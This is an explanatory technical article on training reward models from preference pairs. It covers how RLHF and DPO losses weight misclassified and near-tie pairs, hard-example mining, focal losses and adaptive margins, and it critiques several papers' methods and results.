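# Training reward models on misclassified and near-tie preference pairs: hard-example mining and its risks

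## How rewards are learned from comparisons, and which pairs are hard

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, that estimates how good the response is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train most chat assistants. People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to write responses that get a high reward. RLHF uses comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers.

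Even after training, a reward model sometimes gives the higher reward to the response that the annotator rejected, or gives both responses nearly the same reward. Researchers disagree about what to do with such pairs. Some give them extra weight, since they seem to contain most of what the model has yet to learn. Others give them less weight or discard them, since a pair that a good model gets wrong may be mislabeled. Still others keep them but change the training target. The dispute depends partly on how the training signal works and partly on what "hard" means, since the word covers several different properties of a pair.

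### From a choice to a reward

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Response A is "Ten minutes from when the water boils." Response B is "Four minutes from when the water boils." An annotator prefers A. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form a preference pair. The pair contains no score and doesn't record how much better A is.

Inferring a reward from choices like this one is a case of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, call the inverse problem "highly related" to learning a reward model and remark that the RLHF literature seldom mentions it. In the egg example, the behaviour is the annotator's choice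 of A, which many different rewards would explain. Failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning tries to reduce this ambiguity, called non-identifiability, by concentrating on the pairs that the current reward model misclassifies or scores almost equally.

To get from choices to numbers, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x, and write the reward margin as

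Δ = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected).

The model then sets the probability that an annotator picks the chosen response at

p = σ(Δ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

If the current reward model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.2, the margin is 1 and the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.73. A margin of zero gives a probability of 0.5. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73, because the prediction depends only on the difference, so a reward of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves more generally that adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt to every reward leaves all predicted preferences unchanged.

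Training adjusts the network so that the annotators' actual choices become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the average of

L = −log σ(Δ)

over all pairs. The egg pair contributes 0.31 at a margin of 1, and would contribute 1.31 if the model had the two rewards the other way round. Zhao describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The network itself is often a fine-tuned language model with one extra linear layer on top, which turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number.

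### The weight that ordinary training already gives

Each training step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and the size of the movement depends on the slope of the loss. The derivative of σ is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), so

dL/dΔ = −σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) / σ(Δ) = −(1 − σ(Δ)) = −σ(−Δ).

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the network's parameters θ is

∇L = −σ(−Δ) · ∇[r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)].

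The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, which raises the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's. The factor σ(−Δ) sets the pair's weight in the update and equals the probability the model assigned to the opposite of the annotator's choice.

| Reward margin Δ | Predicted probability of the label, σ(Δ) | Loss | Weight in the gradient, σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
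| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Ordinary training already gives more weight to pairs the model gets wrong. A pair with a margin of −3 counts about 20 times as much as a pair with a margin of 3. Explicit mining of hard pairs increases this difference. For example, tripling the loss on every pair with a negative margin raises the ratio from 20 to 60.

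The weight σ(−Δ) also never exceeds 1, so even the worst misclassified pair counts at most twice as much as a pair with zero margin, although the loss itself keeps growing as the margin becomes more negative. Multiplying a pair's loss removes this limit, whether or not the pair is labeled correctly.

By the formula, this factor is only half its maximum when the two responses have equal scores, though some descriptions put its peak there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reasonably calls the factor a form of "implicit hard-example mining", but it also says that gradients are largest where the two responses have similar scores. The product σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) does peak at a margin of zero. It measures how uncertain the model's prediction is before anyone labels the pair, so it can help decide which pairs to send to an annotator, but it doesn't measure how strongly a pair affects training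 once it has a label.

### The implicit reward in direct preference optimization

Many developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a language model can train on preference pairs directly, and that it then contains a reward implicitly. Their argument starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximise reward while paying a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a fixed reference model. That problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

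π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The term Z(x) is infeasible to compute because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the rejected response's reward is subtracted from the chosen one's. The rest of each reward is the implicit reward, which is β times the log ratio of the trained model's probability for the response to the reference model's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same loss, −log σ(Δ), to the margin Δ between the two implicit rewards.

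The same weight σ(−Δ), with an extra factor β, appears in the gradient formula of Rafailov and colleagues, who label it "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong". They report that a naive version without the weight can make the language model degenerate. This is good evidence that some emphasis on misranked pairs is useful, but it doesn't show whether more emphasis than σ(−Δ) would help.

In DPO, whether a pair counts as misclassified depends on the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response A a log probability of −12 and the rejected response B one of −9, and training changes these to −11 and −10. The margin is β × (1 − (−1)) = 2β, which is positive, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. Yet the trained model is still 2.7 times as likely to produce B as A. Zhao notes that, in general, the DPO margin measures how far the odds have moved from the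 reference model's odds.

At the first step of DPO, the trained model is normally identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair is a near-tie. The margin also scales with β, so when β is 0.1, a margin of 3 requires the log odds to move by 30. A cutoff such as "all pairs with a margin below 0.5" will therefore select very different pairs under DPO and under a separate reward model, even on the same data.

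### Misclassified pairs and near-ties

A misclassified pair has a negative reward margin, meaning the model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. A near-tie has a margin close to zero, whether positive or negative. A pair at −0.1 is both, but a strongly negative margin and a margin of zero have different possible explanations. If the egg pair has a margin of −3, the model scores the four-minute answer much higher, and either it has learned something false or the annotator made a mistake. If the margin is 0, the model scores the two responses equally. It may not yet have learned the feature that distinguishes them, or there may be no meaningful difference between them.

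Whether a pair is misclassified or a near-tie depends on the model and on when in training it is measured. The reward difference for the egg pair may start at 0, fall to −1 while the network learns from other cooking questions, and end at 3. Some researchers who favor dropping hard pairs use a steadier measure, a pair's validation loss under models that were not trained on it, though this also depends on the models. "Hard pair" is the general term, but it means little without a stated measure of difficulty.

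### Four meanings of "near-tie"

The literature also applies "near-tie" and its relatives, such as "ambiguous" or "similar" pairs, to properties that have no necessary connection with the reward margin. Four need separating:

- Equal true value: the two responses are equally good, whatever anyone's score. This is a true tie.
- A small reward margin under the current model. This is the plain sense of near-tie.
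- A small rating gap: annotators, or a model acting as judge, gave the two responses similar scores.
- Similar form: the wording is nearly the same, or the network's internal representations of the two texts lie close together.

A few invented but ordinary cases show how these come apart.

| Pair | True value | Reward margin | Rating gap | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes or four minutes for a firm egg | Far apart | Small, if the model barely registers the number | Large, if the rater cooks | Almost identical |
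| Two good poems about a goldfish | Equal, or near it | Large, if the model favours length | Small | Different |
| Two long proofs, one with a false step | Far apart | Small | Small, if the rater misses the step | Similar |
| A refusal and a compliant answer to a dangerous request | Far apart | Large | Large | Different |

The Bradley–Terry model can represent a true tie as equal rewards and a probability of one half, but it has no outcome called "tie". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the model's first limitation when it says that the model cannot express "equally good" and forces a strict preference. If many annotators judged the two poems and split evenly, the loss would correctly be lowest at a margin of zero. With a 60–40 split, it would be lowest at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But when a dataset holds only one label per pair, the loss keeps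 falling as the margin grows, so training pushes the two poems' rewards apart in whichever direction the one annotator happened to choose. The built-in weight doesn't prevent this, because a true tie scored correctly, at a margin of zero, still gets a weight of 0.5 at every pass, the same as a pair the model has not learned yet.

Rating gaps depend heavily on how people collect the data. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert contrasts a five-point comparison scale that has "tie" in the middle with the eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, which has no midpoint, so annotators must favor one response. An indifferent annotator records a tie on the first scale and a weak preference on the second. A rater scoring responses separately could easily give four out of five to both "Paris." and a fuller sentence about Paris, yet prefer the fuller one when comparing them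 side by side. As Lambert notes, almost everyone then reduces the result to chosen and rejected before training, so strong and weak preferences enter the loss in the same form.

Similarity of form has an effect on training that the weight σ(−Δ) does not capture. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, analysed the bracketed part of the gradient, which the weight multiplies. A standard reward model computes r = w·h + b, where h is the vector that the network's last layer produces for a text and w is the final linear layer. The margin is then w·(h_chosen − h_rejected), and the gradient for the final layer has length

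σ(−Δ) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖.

The update to the rest of the network has an upper bound of the same form, so the size of an update is roughly the model's error times the distance between the two representations. Two pairs misclassified at a margin of −1 both have an error of 0.73, but if the representations in one pair are ten times as far apart as in the other, that pair moves the final layer ten times as much.

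The formula also shows how two of the four meanings, a small margin and similar representations, are related. Since Δ is the product of w with the difference between the representations, two nearly identical representations must have a small margin. The egg pair is therefore likely to be a near-tie, because its texts are so similar. But a pair of unrelated poems may also be a near-tie, because two texts can have very different representations and still have a small margin if the final layer ignores the differences.

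Xie and colleagues checked the effect on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. Among pairs with almost the same margin, gradients grew steadily with distance. The reasoning category, which includes code pairs that differ by one decisive bug, had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. The table of weights above therefore needs a qualification, because ordinary training gives more weight to misclassified pairs in general but can neglect those whose responses look alike.

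NormBT divides each pair's loss by the distance between the two responses' representations, relative to a running average. With 80,000 training pairs from a mixed public collection, accuracy on the reasoning category rose from 75.4% to 80.7% for a model with 2 billion parameters, and from 71.7% to 76.9% for one with 3 billion. Overall averages rose by only one to two points, and some other categories declined slightly. Without the running average, the smaller model's overall score fell to 67.8%, compared with 72.3% for ordinary training. The models are small, but the results give fairly good support for the narrow claim that pairs with similar wording can hold a clear and learnable difference.

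### Where hard-example mining came from

Concentrating training on mistakes is an older idea than reward models. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1995, builds a strong classifier from many weak ones, each trained on reweighted data. As Freund and Schapire (1999) explain in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, each round multiplies the weight of every misclassified example by e^α and that of every correct one by e^−α, then rescales the weights, where α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε) and ε is the weighted error rate. With an error rate of 20%, the weights of misclassified examples double and those of correct ones halve before rescaling, so the misclassified examples carry half the total weight in the next round. Freund and Schapire also warn that boosting seems "especially susceptible to noise". Freund, Iyer and colleagues (2003), in *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining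 Preferences*, extended the method to ranking, where the aim is to minimise the weighted number of misordered pairs. In their film example, they gave pairs of films with equal ratings a feedback value of zero, which excluded those ties from training.

A second line runs through computer vision. A program that looks for objects in a photograph must reject an enormous number of background patches, nearly all of them easy. From the 1990s researchers collected the patches that set off false alarms and trained on those. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, moved the selection inside each training step: score about 4,000 candidate regions from two images with the current network, and update on the 128 with the highest loss, after removing near-duplicates. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object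 Detection*, kept every example and shrank the easy ones instead. Their focal loss multiplies the ordinary loss by a factor that depends on p, the probability the model gives to the correct label:

FL = −(1 − p)^γ log p.

At γ = 2, the setting that worked best in the experiments, the focal loss reduces the loss on an example with p = 0.9 to a hundredth of its ordinary value, but keeps at least a quarter of the loss when p is 0.5 or lower. Training with the focal loss gave an average precision of 36.0 on a standard detection benchmark, compared with 32.8 for the best version of online hard example mining tested.

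Focal loss can be applied to preference pairs by setting p = σ(Δ). With γ = 2, the derivative given by Lin and colleagues yields a weight of about 0.0003 at a margin Δ of 3, 0.30 at zero and 1.13 at −3. A badly misclassified pair therefore gets about 3,600 times the weight of a confidently correct one, compared with 20 times in ordinary training. It gets nearly four times the weight of a near-tie, compared with about two times in ordinary training.

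The reason for the focal loss's design applies less easily to preference data. Lin and colleagues built the loss for settings with perhaps a thousand background examples to every object, and they describe it as doing the opposite of a robust loss, which limits the influence of outliers. Preference data have no such class imbalance, because every pair has one chosen and one rejected response. They may still contain a surplus of easy pairs, but anyone using the loss has to check this for each dataset, and also check that the pairs with the highest loss are not simply outliers.

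## The case for giving hard pairs more weight

Many reward functions usually fit the same set of comparisons. Nearly all of them score a polite reply above an insult, so once a reward model has learned that pair, further training on it rules out few of them. They differ more on pairs such as the two egg answers, whose texts are almost identical. Supporters of upweighting conclude that training should concentrate on the pairs a model still gets wrong or can't yet separate, because those pairs show where the reward is still undetermined.

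Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) make this argument most fully in *Learning from Failures*. They call such hard pairs failures and compare them to a classifier's support vectors, the few examples near the boundary that determine its position. They also prove that stricter constraints on failures shrink the feasible reward set, although a smaller set isn't necessarily closer to the true reward.

A more practical argument, made by Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) in *APLOT*, is that ordinary reward models overfit easy pairs and separate similar responses poorly. Each easy pair has little weight in ordinary training, but many easy pairs together can still outweigh a few hard ones. Both arguments require the labels on hard pairs to be mostly right, since extra weight on a wrong label makes the error worse.

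### Failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning

Patel and colleagues designed their algorithm to audit language models that have already gone through RLHF. The aim is to recover the reward that drove the change. For each prompt, the model's output after RLHF counts as chosen, and its output before RLHF counts as rejected. No annotator compares the two texts, so the label records only which version of the model produced each output. In the paper's theoretical part, the reward is linear, R(o) = θ · h(o), where h(o) is a fixed vector that a pretrained model computes for output o and θ holds the parameters to learn.

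Each training step t starts with a small batch of pairs and their margins Δ under the current reward. A margin test then flags every pair with Δ at or below a threshold γ_t as a failure. A threshold of −0.5 flags only clear errors, while one of 0.5 also flags near-ties. If the texts have labels such as "toxic" and "harmless", a label test can also flag any output whose reward has the wrong sign, such as a toxic text with a positive reward.

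The label test depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, but a loss computed from reward differences does not determine this. If every reward were 5 higher, most toxic texts might have positive rewards, and the test would flag all of those. The pseudocode also reverses the inequality for rejected outputs, so it would flag the ones the model scores correctly. This is presumably a misprint, since the main text states the rule correctly.

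The algorithm works with either of two standard losses. Max-margin inverse reinforcement learning uses

L = max(0, M − Δ),

which is zero once the margin reaches M. Max-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses

L = −log σ(Δ/τ),

where τ is a temperature. At τ = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For failures, the algorithm raises M to a larger value M_fail, or lowers τ to τ_fail, or simply multiplies the loss.

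Under the margin test, raising the required margin changes the updates only if the threshold γ_t is above M. Suppose M is 0.8, M_fail is 1.5 and the egg pair has a margin of 0.3. Its loss rises from 0.5 to 1.2, but the slope is −1 in both cases, so the update is the same size. The larger requirement would change the update only when the pair's margin is between 0.8 and 1.5, and the pair loses its flag as soon as Δ passes γ_t. Lowering the temperature does change the slope. At τ = 0.5, the weight of a tied pair doubles from 0.5 to 1, and the weight of a pair at −1 rises from 0.73 to 1.76, but the weight of a pair at 1 falls slightly, from 0.27 to 0.24. A lower temperature therefore puts more weight on errors and ties but less on pairs that the model already separates well.

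The reward itself has two parts, which Patel and colleagues call paths. They describe a base path that learns from all pairs and a failure path that learns only from failures. The total is

R(o) = (θ_D · h(o) + b_D) + (θ_F · h(o) + b_F),

with D for the base path and F for the failure path. The algorithm minimises

L_t = L_base + λ_t L_fail(S_t) + (λ_t/2) ‖w_F‖²,

where S_t is a sample of the flagged pairs, λ_t is the weight on failures, and the last term penalises large parameters in the failure path. Patel and colleagues intend the separation to let failures correct the reward without disturbing what the base path has learned.

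In the linear case, the two paths add up to (θ_D + θ_F) · h(o) plus a constant, so together they can represent exactly the same rewards as a single linear model. The split can therefore help only through the penalty and through which pairs update which path. The penalty can't do much by itself because it applies only to the failure path. For any given total reward, the combined loss is lowest when θ_F is zero and the base path produces the whole reward. Any benefit must then depend mostly on which pairs update which path, but the pseudocode minimises one combined loss and doesn't specify which terms update which path.

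Two schedules control the emphasis over time. The weight λ_t started at 10 in the experiments and decayed exponentially, to limit overfitting to noise late in training. If both loss terms average over the whole batch, a flagged pair in the sample initially counts 11 times as much as an unflagged pair with the same margin, even before any change of temperature. The threshold γ_t is supposed to move from clear errors to subtler ones. But the version that flagged failures by margin cut the share of pairs treated as failures from 20% to zero over 100 rounds. As the share shrinks, only the worst errors are still selected, which seems to be the opposite order, although those errors may become milder as the model improves.

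### Results on detoxification

Patel and colleagues tested the method on four small language models, with 135 million to 410 million parameters. They first trained each model with RLHF to write less toxic text, using a public toxicity classifier as the true reward. For each model family, they then generated 20,000 pairs from prompts likely to provoke toxic replies. The reward model was a two-layer neural network on top of a small sentence encoder, whereas the theory assumes a linear model. Two such networks together can represent functions that one can't, so a second path may add capacity as well as correction.

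They used the learned reward as a toxicity classifier and reported the following scores for the 410-million-parameter model. F1 combines precision and recall. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmless text gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen toxic one.

| Loss | How failures are flagged | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | No extra emphasis | 0.747 | 0.894 |
| Max-entropy | No extra emphasis | 0.760 | 0.885 |
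| Max-margin | True labels | 0.749 | 0.904 |
| Max-entropy | True labels | 0.757 | 0.909 |
| Max-margin | Reward margin | 0.770 | 0.898 |
| Max-entropy | Reward margin | 0.802 | 0.922 |

The best version used max-entropy with flags from the reward margin, and improved AUC and F1 by about 0.04 each. Flags from the true labels raised AUC but left F1 almost unchanged, even though true labels should identify mistakes more reliably. This may be partly because the zero in the label test is arbitrary. The best classifier also did worse than standard max-entropy on the paper's measure of fidelity to the true reward.

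On 10,000 comments from a public toxicity dataset, the best version was 82.5% accurate and standard max-entropy was 77.0% accurate. Only the best version was right on 1,001 comments, and only the standard method was right on 457. Both were right on 7,245 and both wrong on 1,297. The gain is far too large to be explained by chance in which comments were tested, but the method introduced almost one new error for every two it removed. Obscene comments improved most, with 496 errors removed and 89 introduced, while threats were nearly even, with 31 removed and 24 introduced. Patel and colleagues read the counts as evidence that the gains concentrate on hard examples. But when two classifiers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so the 1,001 cases would be errors of the standard method whatever caused the improvement.

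The retraining test is more useful because it checks what happens when a developer optimises the recovered reward. Patel and colleagues retrained the original 360-million-parameter model with RLHF, using different rewards. About 9% of its outputs were toxic with the standard recovered reward, 6% with the failure-aware one and 4% with the true reward. Failure-aware training closed about three fifths of the gap between the standard recovered reward and the true reward, but the test covered only one small model and one kind of behaviour.

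The paper reports no ablation, meaning a run with one component removed, for the second path, the schedules or the penalty. It also has no baseline that simply multiplies the loss on failures. The results are therefore decent evidence that the full method beats treating pairs equally on this task, but they don't show which component is responsible. Emphasizing the flagged pairs also can't help much if they contain no difference to learn. When few pairs contrasted a toxic output with a harmless one, the failure-aware method did no better than the baselines and sometimes slightly worse.

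### Keeping only the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap

Upweighting can also happen before training, by choosing which pairs to keep. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, measure difficulty with a pair of existing models, one that has already had DPO and the version of it from before DPO. Their "gap" is the reward margin computed from implicit rewards. The procedure has three steps:

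1. Compute the implicit reward of both responses in every pair, which takes four forward passes per pair (two responses through two models).
2. Sort the pairs from the smallest gap to the largest.
3. Keep the first 10% and train a different model on them.

In the main experiments, Qi and colleagues selected pairs using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its reference model, then trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model. They used four datasets. SHP contains 385,000 human preferences, and the other three each contain between 61,000 and 100,000 pairs with mostly automated labels. One of the three is Skywork, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues assembled from public sources (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024). Mathematics and code make up almost half of it. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

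| Training data | Overall: hardest 10% | Overall: random 10% | Overall: all data | Reasoning: hardest 10% | Reasoning: random 10% | Reasoning: all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 83.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 69.0 | 68.9 | 70.6 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 75.6 | 77.2 |

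The hardest tenth of the pairs scored 1.3 to 4.0 points higher overall than a random tenth on every dataset. This is the fairest comparison, since both subsets are the same size, and it's good evidence that the selection finds useful pairs. The results against the full data are more mixed. Qi and colleagues state that their subset wins in over 67.5% of cases, but it wins 11 of the 20 comparisons in their table of reward-model results, which covers four categories and a total for each dataset. The full data had the higher total on three of the four datasets.

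On three of the four datasets, reward models trained on the hardest tenth of the pairs scored lower on reasoning than those trained on a random tenth. On Skywork, the reasoning score fell from 83.5% with all the data to 61.4% with the hardest tenth. Most of that loss comes from having less data, because the score also fell to 63.4% with a random tenth. On RLHFlow, the selection itself seems to have caused most of the loss, since the score fell by less than 2 points with a random tenth and by more than 7 with the hardest tenth. A developer who cares about mathematics or code therefore has reason to be wary of this selection rule, even though it improves the overall average.

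Qi and colleagues also used the subsets to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO, and measured how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to a baseline's, correcting for length. The hardest tenth scored about 1 percentage point higher than a random tenth on each dataset. On Skywork, the hardest tenth scored 20.6%, compared with 19.6% for a random tenth and 18.1% for the full data. A random tenth also beat the full data, so the hardest tenth's lead over the full data is weak evidence for the value of hard pairs. Overall, the results still favour hard pairs, which contradicts studies that get better results from easy ones.

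#### A mismatch between the argument and the rule

The theoretical argument is weaker than the results. Qi and colleagues argue that a small gap gives a large gradient, since the weight σ(−Δ) is largest at zero among pairs with non-negative gaps. They set negative gaps aside as undesirable. But the algorithm sorts by the signed gap, not by its absolute value, so it selects the most misclassified pairs first. If the selecting model misclassifies more than 10% of a dataset, the selected tenth contains only misclassified pairs. Qi and colleagues also argue that predictions are most uncertain at a gap of zero, but this would favour near-ties over badly misclassified pairs.

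The gradient argument also uses the wrong model, because the gap comes from the selecting model while the gradients that matter come from the model being trained. In DPO, all margins start at zero, so every pair begins with the same weight regardless of its gap under the selector. Qi and colleagues in effect reply that a pair that is difficult for one model is also difficult for others. When they selected Skywork pairs with Gemma and Tulu models, the overall scores were 74.9% and 75.0%, compared with 75.9% with Llama. This shows that the rule doesn't depend heavily on one selector, though similar scores don't prove that the selectors chose the same pairs.

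A test of different subset sizes on SHP suggests a limit to how far training should concentrate on the hardest pairs. Accuracy was 62.8% with the hardest 5%, 70.6% with 10%, 71.1% with 15%, and about 70% from 30% upwards. The result at 5% is probably low because the most badly misclassified pairs in SHP are poor training data by themselves, and the rule probably works because the next few percent make up for them. Too little data is an unlikely explanation, since the 5% subset still has about 19,000 pairs. Training on a random tenth of Skywork, which is fewer than 8,000 pairs, reached 71.9%, although the datasets differ.

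Choosing the longest tenth of Skywork pairs gave 73.0%, so length explains perhaps only a quarter of the gain over random selection. The whole procedure, including computing the gaps, took 83 minutes on Skywork, compared with 126 for DPO on all the data. It used 90% less data but saved only about a third of the time.

### Choosing harder rejected responses

A developer who has many responses to each prompt can create hard pairs instead of finding them. In *HPS* (hard preference sampling), Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated 100 responses per prompt and scored them with an existing reward model. They measure difficulty by the score of the rejected response, which is hard if it scores nearly as well as the chosen one. They argue that a model that learns to reject hard responses will also reject worse ones more easily.

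At each step the method draws one rejected response with probability proportional to e^(γs), where s is its score and γ sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. With three rejected responses scored 2, 1 and 0, the method draws them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time at γ = 1. At γ = 5 it draws the highest-scoring response 99% of the time, and at γ = −5 it draws the lowest-scoring one just as often.

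The derivation assumes that γ is greater than 1, but in the experiments Zou and colleagues raised γ from −5 to 5 during training. So the method favours easy rejected responses at first and hard ones only later. Its results therefore support training from easy to hard more than they support constant emphasis on hard pairs.

The loss contains another change. With N rejected responses for a prompt, a single draw gives

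L = −log[e^(r_chosen) / (e^(r_chosen) + N e^(r_rejected))] = −log σ(Δ − log N).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a required margin of log N, or about 4.6 for 100 responses. If the implementation keeps the factor N, the margin applies to easy and hard pairs alike and pushes all the rewards further apart.

The comparison with ordinary DPO is informative because the DPO baseline uses easy pairs, matching the best response with the worst. On a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the average difference in log ratios between chosen and rejected responses was 2.72 with hard preference sampling and 0.35 with DPO. But a separate reward model gave new responses nearly the same score, 0.430 for hard preference sampling and 0.431 for DPO. The wider separation is thus weak evidence of better behaviour, especially as the factor N would also widen it. A language model judge picked hard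 preference sampling's responses in 59% of cases and DPO's in 14%, and rated the rest as ties. In a study with 20 human raters and 30 prompts, the average rating for hard preference sampling was only modestly higher, at 3.93 out of 5 compared with 3.82 for DPO.

### Adaptive margins

A developer can require a larger reward margin on some pairs instead of changing which pairs go into training. The loss becomes −log σ(Δ − μ), where μ is the extra margin for that pair. With μ = 1, a pair at Δ = 1 gets the same weight as a tied pair in ordinary training.

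Li and colleagues make μ larger when two responses have similar meanings and the model gives them similar rewards. For each chosen response i and rejected response j in a batch, they compute a cost

C_ij = ½ S_ij + ½ (1 − σ(r_i − r_j)),

where S_ij is the similarity of the model's internal representations and ½ is the setting that worked best. They then use optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost, and take the cost of matching each chosen response as its margin μ_i.

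The matching also compares responses to different prompts, which is questionable because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine reward differences between prompts. The formula as printed also limits every margin to 1/B, where B is the batch size, because each chosen response has a share of 1/B in the matching and the cost is never above 1. For a batch of 32 that limit is about 0.03, which would barely change the loss, so the code may rescale the margins.

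The gains that Li and colleagues report from adaptive margins are large in one setting and doubtful in another. With 40,000 training pairs, their 2-billion-parameter model averaged 74.1% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for ordinary training and 66.1% for a fixed margin of 1, though they took the baseline figures from an earlier paper. After they added 20% label noise to another training set, their model averaged 76.2% on three tests, compared with 72.4% for ordinary training, so the extra margin didn't make noise more harmful there. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained from scratch on the Skywork pairs scored 92.1%, below the 92.5% of the model that Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained on the Skywork collection with the ordinary loss. Further training with adaptive margins raised the second model's score to 94.4%, but Li and colleagues didn't compare it with a model given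 the same extra training under the ordinary loss.

Other methods base the emphasis on the quality gap between the responses. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises the Bradley–Terry loss for ignoring differences in quality between pairs, and links this to overfitting on noisy data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a loss that multiplies a good-versus-bad pair by 10, a pair from neighbouring quality levels by 3 and a pair from the same level by 1. Although called "margins", these numbers are weights that favour pairs with a large rating gap. They can still upweight some of the model's failures, because a reward model can misclassify a pair that annotators considered obvious.

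### Focal losses for reward models

Focal loss has also reached reward models. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of Chinese open-weight language models, describes a reward model trained on up to 2.4 million pairs. Its developers wanted to avoid overfitting to the many easy ones. Their focal ranking loss is

L = −(1 − 2 max(0, P − ½))^γ log P,

with P = σ(Δ) and γ = 2. For a misclassified pair, P is below ½, the factor in front equals 1 and the ordinary loss remains. For a correctly ranked pair, the factor simplifies to 4(1 − P)², which is four times the factor in the original focal loss.

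Comparing gradients shows that this loss doesn't emphasise misclassified pairs the way one might expect. The table gives a pair's weight in the gradient, −dL/dΔ, for several of the losses above.

| Reward margin Δ | Ordinary loss | Temperature 0.5 | Extra margin of 1 | Focal loss, γ = 2 | InternLM2 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
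| Just above 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Just below 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 0.98 | 1.13 | 0.95 |

Under the InternLM2 loss, pairs that the model has only just ranked correctly get the largest weight, more than twice that of pairs it has only just misranked. The jump occurs because the discount starts at a margin of zero, and above that point a larger margin reduces the loss in two ways. The loss therefore upweights near-ties that the model ranks correctly and leaves the weights of misclassified pairs unchanged. The InternLM2 report gives no ablation of this choice.

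Liu, Zeng and colleagues later tested both focal losses by training a 27-billion-parameter reward model on their 80,000 pairs. On RewardBench, the ordinary loss averaged 93.8%, the original focal loss 93.6% and the InternLM2 version 93.4%. The original focal loss did slightly better than the ordinary loss on the harder chat category (91.8% compared with 91.4%) and on reasoning (96.5% compared with 96.1%), but worse on ordinary chat (94.3% compared with 95.8%). Differences this small could easily be noise, so the test shows no clear harm and no overall benefit. The setting may also have suited focal losses poorly, since they are meant for data with a large surplus of easy examples and the team had already filtered theirs heavily. The evidence is less favourable in DPO, where Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *FocalPO* that a focal factor favouring misclassified pairs did worse than plain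 DPO.

Developers still give hard pairs more weight. *AdaJudge* (2026) combines a focal factor with a weight that grows with the square root of the preference's strength. The largest weights therefore go to pairs that the model ranks wrongly despite a strong recorded preference. Misclassified pairs with a weak preference, where a labelling mistake is more plausible, get less weight.

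## The case for discounting or dropping hard pairs

The main argument for giving hard pairs less weight is that training on pairs the model never learns does more harm than good, even if their labels are correct. Each update that widens a pair's margin also changes the model's behaviour on other pairs and, in DPO, moves the model further from its reference model. Supporters have developed this argument mostly for DPO, so most of the evidence concerns the implicit rewards of language models.

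### Pairs that DPO fails to correct

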